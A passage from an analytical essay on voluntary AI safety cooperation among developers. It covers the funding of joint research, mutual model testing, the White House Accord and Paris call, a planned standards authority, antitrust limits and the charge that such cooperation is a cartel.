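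The Alignment Project is larger and divides control differently. UK AISI created it, and OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would contribute $7.5 million. According to Business Today, this brought the total to more than £27 million ($34 million), so OpenAI's share is a little over a fifth. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, sometimes with computing resources and expert advice. Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's grant, and UK AISI selects the projects. OpenAI has no influence on the selection and says its money will support more of the projects that the existing process has already vetted.

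A donor with no say can't steer research away from embarrassing questions, and researchers have less reason to choose topics that will please it. The donor also gets much less for its money than it could have. OpenAI gains some goodwill and perhaps some useful ideas, but anyone can use the published results, including its competitors, so the gift is close to a pure contribution to a public good.

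The fund's choice of subjects makes it more likely to pay for work that would not otherwise happen. Developers have commercial reasons to make their models more reliable, but few to study computational complexity or game theory. OpenAI similarly argues that outside teams can pursue ideas that fit no single organisation's plans. OpenAI's money would add much less if the British government responded by contributing less.

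Neither OpenAI nor its rivals are obliged to give more money. UK AISI could ask the next donor for a conditional pledge, such as $7.5 million if at least three other developers give the same. Four such gifts would raise $30 million, nearly doubling the fund. But researchers would get none of this money if one developer held out, whereas OpenAI's unconditional gift was available at once.

### Two developers test each other

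In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a joint exercise in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Neither had authority over the other, and each could penalize the other mainly by publishing criticism or refusing to repeat the exercise.

A rival that acts as an inspector has the skills to find faults and gains commercially if customers hear about them, so it is less likely than a hired auditor to be lenient. But it may exaggerate the faults, and two rivals testing each other at the same time can tacitly agree to go easy on each other. Publishing the methods along with the results limits both exaggeration and leniency, because other researchers can then repeat the tests.

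The exercise covered only publicly available models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the two companies may have avoided unreleased models because they feared competition authorities, though commercial secrecy would also explain the choice. Testing a model after release can't prevent harm it has already done, and outsiders can run many of the same tests themselves. The exercise mainly added the developers' internal tests, which outsiders don't have. Testing unreleased models would be more valuable, but each company would learn what its competitor was about to sell.

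### Pledges to let evaluators in

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI promised to match it, but the pledges created no joint body. Each developer chooses its own evaluators and negotiates its own terms. A developer that gives its evaluators too little access loses some of its reputation but owes the other developer nothing.

That loss of reputation may make it harder for a company to recruit. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that he asks candidates who join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Because good researchers are scarce, this works like a private reward for safety,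 and it requires no agreement between the companies.

thezvi likes this effect but points out a weakness. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices whether or not they matter to them, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of what attracts people. The reward also goes to practices that candidates have heard of. An announcement that evaluators have arrived is good for recruiting even if their access later turns out to be narrow, and few candidates will read the terms.

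Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation alongside the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the proposals, which also include risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model and independent tests that could lead the government to block a release. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, which fits the weakest-link rule.

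### The White House Accord and the Paris call

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The Accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each signatory pays for its own controls and hires its own auditor. The Accord therefore attracted companies that had opposed other schemes, including Meta, but it involves very little joint work.

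At first the Accord had no timetable for the public to follow. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and companies agreed on several dates in December:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models don't enter systems in unexpected ways |
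| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to enforce through publicity, since journalists can ask in January which companies have hired an auditor, but it will be much harder for them to learn whether the auditor does good work. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can reward leniency, as polluting plants in Gujarat could before the trial.

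The Accord has no legal penalty, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation. This threat is poorly targeted as a punishment, because new rules would fall on every signatory, whichever one had failed, and a careless company would bear only part of the burden it caused. The rules would hardly punish Anthropic and OpenAI, which have asked for regulation. A company that opposes regulation has more to fear, but only if it believes that its own behaviour will determine whether the rules are imposed. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

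In November, ten AI companies and six governments, including Canada's and France's, signed a second text, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed, that others could still sign, and that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the text.

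Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Forum, signed both the Accord and the Paris call, and are helping to plan a new standards authority. Google has done the same, except that it did not sign the Paris call. Meta has joined the Forum and signed the Accord. When arrangements overlap like this, a company can join only the least demanding ones and still say it takes part in joint safety work. Outsiders should therefore pay more attention to what each text requires than to how many a company has signed.

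### A standards authority that does not yet exist

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI to do more than the Forum does. They were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. They had first hoped for one with federal oversight. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Information. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

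The authority would support third-party tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also define what the developers' existing voluntary promises require in practice, which could be its most useful task. For example, a written definition of employee-level access would have shown whether OpenAI had kept its promise to match Anthropic.

In September, the working group had still not made many of the important choices, including the terms of membership and whether the authority should test models itself or leave this to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already does some testing but may lack the resources for more. Meta and most developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would probably not be assessed in the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models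 became capable enough.

According to The Straits Times, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, who first proposed such a body, wrote that it would need substantial funds, mostly from industry, to attract experts and pay for computing power. If three founders paid equal shares, each could remove a third of the budget by leaving, so the body would be cautious about failing a founder's model. Members could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance, so that leaving would not immediately save them money.

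The voting rule also affects which standard a joint body adopts. In the earlier weakest-link example, Developers A, B and C would prefer everyone to work at levels of 3, 2 and 1 respectively. If standards need unanimous support, Developer C will block anything above 1. A majority would choose 2, which is also the level with the largest surplus for the group. But Developer C would then gain nothing, compared with 0.5 at a level of 1, so it would need some further benefit to stay. Majority voting can therefore produce better standards than unanimity, provided that membership brings other benefits.

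The same condition limits what the authority can do to a member that breaks the rules. The companies modelled the authority on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. American law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the industry under a government agency's supervision. But a developer could leave a voluntary authority if a fine cost more than membership was worth. If large customers or insurers insisted on certification, it would be more valuable and expulsion would do a member more harm.

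Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that no report had yet described the authority's enforcement powers. The choice of leaders could also create conflicts of interest. According to 李, the candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, although the working group had not approached everyone on its list. METR works inside two of the founding companies and might need certification from the authority. Advisers with such ties could recuse themselves from decisions about their own organisations. Excluding everyone with such ties might make it hard to find expert advisers, because the field is small.

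The Information reported that the authority's launch was planned for around the turn of the year. There was no public sign of it by early December, so a news aggregator's claim that the companies had already founded the authority appears premature. The plans come from unnamed sources, so the final body could look quite different.

### What competition law allows

All these arrangements bring together companies that are supposed to compete. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves and judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. The lawfulness of a safety agreement depends on its details, but some kinds carry much less risk than others.

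| What developers do together | Legal position under American law | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share warnings of cyberattacks | A 2015 law exempts exchanges of threat indicators and defences for cybersecurity purposes | Low |
| Run joint safety research and tests | Can qualify for the rule of reason and for limits on damages | Fairly low |
| Share findings about unreleased models | No clear exemption, and the exchange may reveal commercial plans | Uncertain |
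| Agree to pause development or delay releases | May count as an agreement to restrict output | High |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. A successful claimant can recover only its actual losses, instead of the usual triple damages, and the companies may recover their legal fees in some cases. But the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

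Legal uncertainty can prevent useful work even when the companies would win in court. Suppose a joint test of unreleased models is worth $2 million to each of two developers and $20 million to the public. A 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost each developer $50 million to fight adds an expected cost of $2.5 million each, so they would cancel the test. If they could recover half of their legal costs, the expected cost would fall to $1.25 million each and the test would go ahead.

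A coordinated pause is the hardest case. Developers would tell one another when a model failed a safety threshold, stop work on similar models, and resume once they had dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure, but that it looks a lot like a restriction of output. He gives the example of OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI, and to start helping it. Stopping might be OpenAI's decision alone, and the Sherman Act applies only where there is an agreement. But helping would need the other project's consent, which could turn the whole plan into an unlawful agreement.

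This explains why Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but developers that agree to slow down together risk breaking the law. Chris Lehane of OpenAI thought that developers could cooperate without an exemption. The two positions conflict less if they concern different kinds of cooperation. Common standards and shared threat reports have a good chance of being legal under existing law, as the Forum's exchange suggests, while an agreement on the pace of development probably needs new legislation or approval from the authorities.

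Critics are suspicious of the request, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. A broad exemption would be risky, because companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could easily go on to discuss prices. Felstead proposes that Congress instead allow joint restrictions on output only if they respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. In the meantime, the competition authorities could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or developers could ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan in advance.

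Without any agreement between rivals, a developer can delay its own work, or the government can impose a delay on all of them. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a new advanced model in research on future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at the same point. The difference between 14 days and 60 or more roughly indicates how much longer a developer may be willing to wait when its rivals must wait too, although Anthropic may also prefer to start with a short trial.

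### The charge that safety is a cover for a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but The Straits Times quotes him objecting over who writes the rules, who may take part and whose interests the rules protect.

An ordinary cartel restricts its members' output to raise prices, which usually helps outside competitors because they can sell more at the higher price. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic merely slowed down together, Cohere might gain customers. Cohere has more to fear from standards that raise smaller companies' costs. Suppose a certified audit costs $10 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion, but 5% for one that earns $200 million. If customers insisted on certification,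 the smaller company might have to leave the market even if its models were safe.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a similar argument against Amodei's proposals for legislation. Ya Libnan quotes him as calling the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argues that a large developer with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but companies that build many small custom models can't. According to 李, some people in the industry also worry that the planned authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models.

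Supporters of joint standards can answer that the proposals cover only the most capable models. Hassabis asked for tests of the most powerful systems, and the authority's first assessments would probably leave out most developers of open models. A small company that adapts an existing model would then pay nothing. But the authority would define which models count as frontier, so its founders could later lower the threshold to cover a promising competitor's models. Exempting small developers also carries a safety risk. According to Ya Libnan, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

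Another answer is that some of the proposed rules would burden the leading companies most. A developer that relies heavily on its own models for research loses more from a waiting period than one that doesn't. According to InfoCom, Amodei would also leave companies liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would probably ask for immunity instead. This is reasonable evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and also profit from keeping its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should be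 allowed to police itself.

The dispute is partly about control, not safety rules as such, since Cohere signed the Paris call along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments helped write that text, and it is open to other companies. The planned authority could answer much of Gomez's complaint by publishing draft standards for comment, giving smaller developers seats on its board, and setting fees and audit costs in proportion to revenue. An outside body would also have to hear appeals from companies the authority refused to certify. If the founders rejected such terms without a good safety reason, the cartel charge would be much more convincing.

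### The arrangements side by side

None of these arrangements has a known fine for a member that does too little. In the table, "undisclosed" means that no terms are public, and "undecided" means that the organisers had not settled the point as of the latest reports.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who benefits | Whom it can exclude | Who checks | What happens to a member that does too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
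| Frontier Model Forum's information sharing | Members, through fees; amounts undisclosed | Members first | Developers that are not members | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| AI Safety Fund | Developers and philanthropic donors | Grant holders and users of their research | Applicants it turns down | The fund's administrators check the grants | No known penalty for donors |
| Alignment Project | Several donors; $7.5 million from OpenAI | Grant holders and users of their research | Applicants it turns down | UK AISI | No known penalty for donors |
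| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of 2025 | Division of costs undisclosed | Both developers and readers of the results | All other developers | Each developer checks the other | The other can criticise it or refuse to repeat the tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and Accenture both invest; other payments largely undisclosed | The developer, and the public if evaluators publish | Evaluators the developer doesn't choose | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
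| White House Accord | Each signatory, for its own controls and auditor | Signatories and the public | Undisclosed | Auditors that the signatories hire, and board committees | No legal penalty; possible regulation of all |
| Paris call | Undisclosed | Signatories and the public | Open to new signatories | Some independent testers; details undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided; Hassabis favours mostly industry money | Members, and the public if the standards work | Undecided | Certified auditors, and perhaps the authority itself | Undisclosed |
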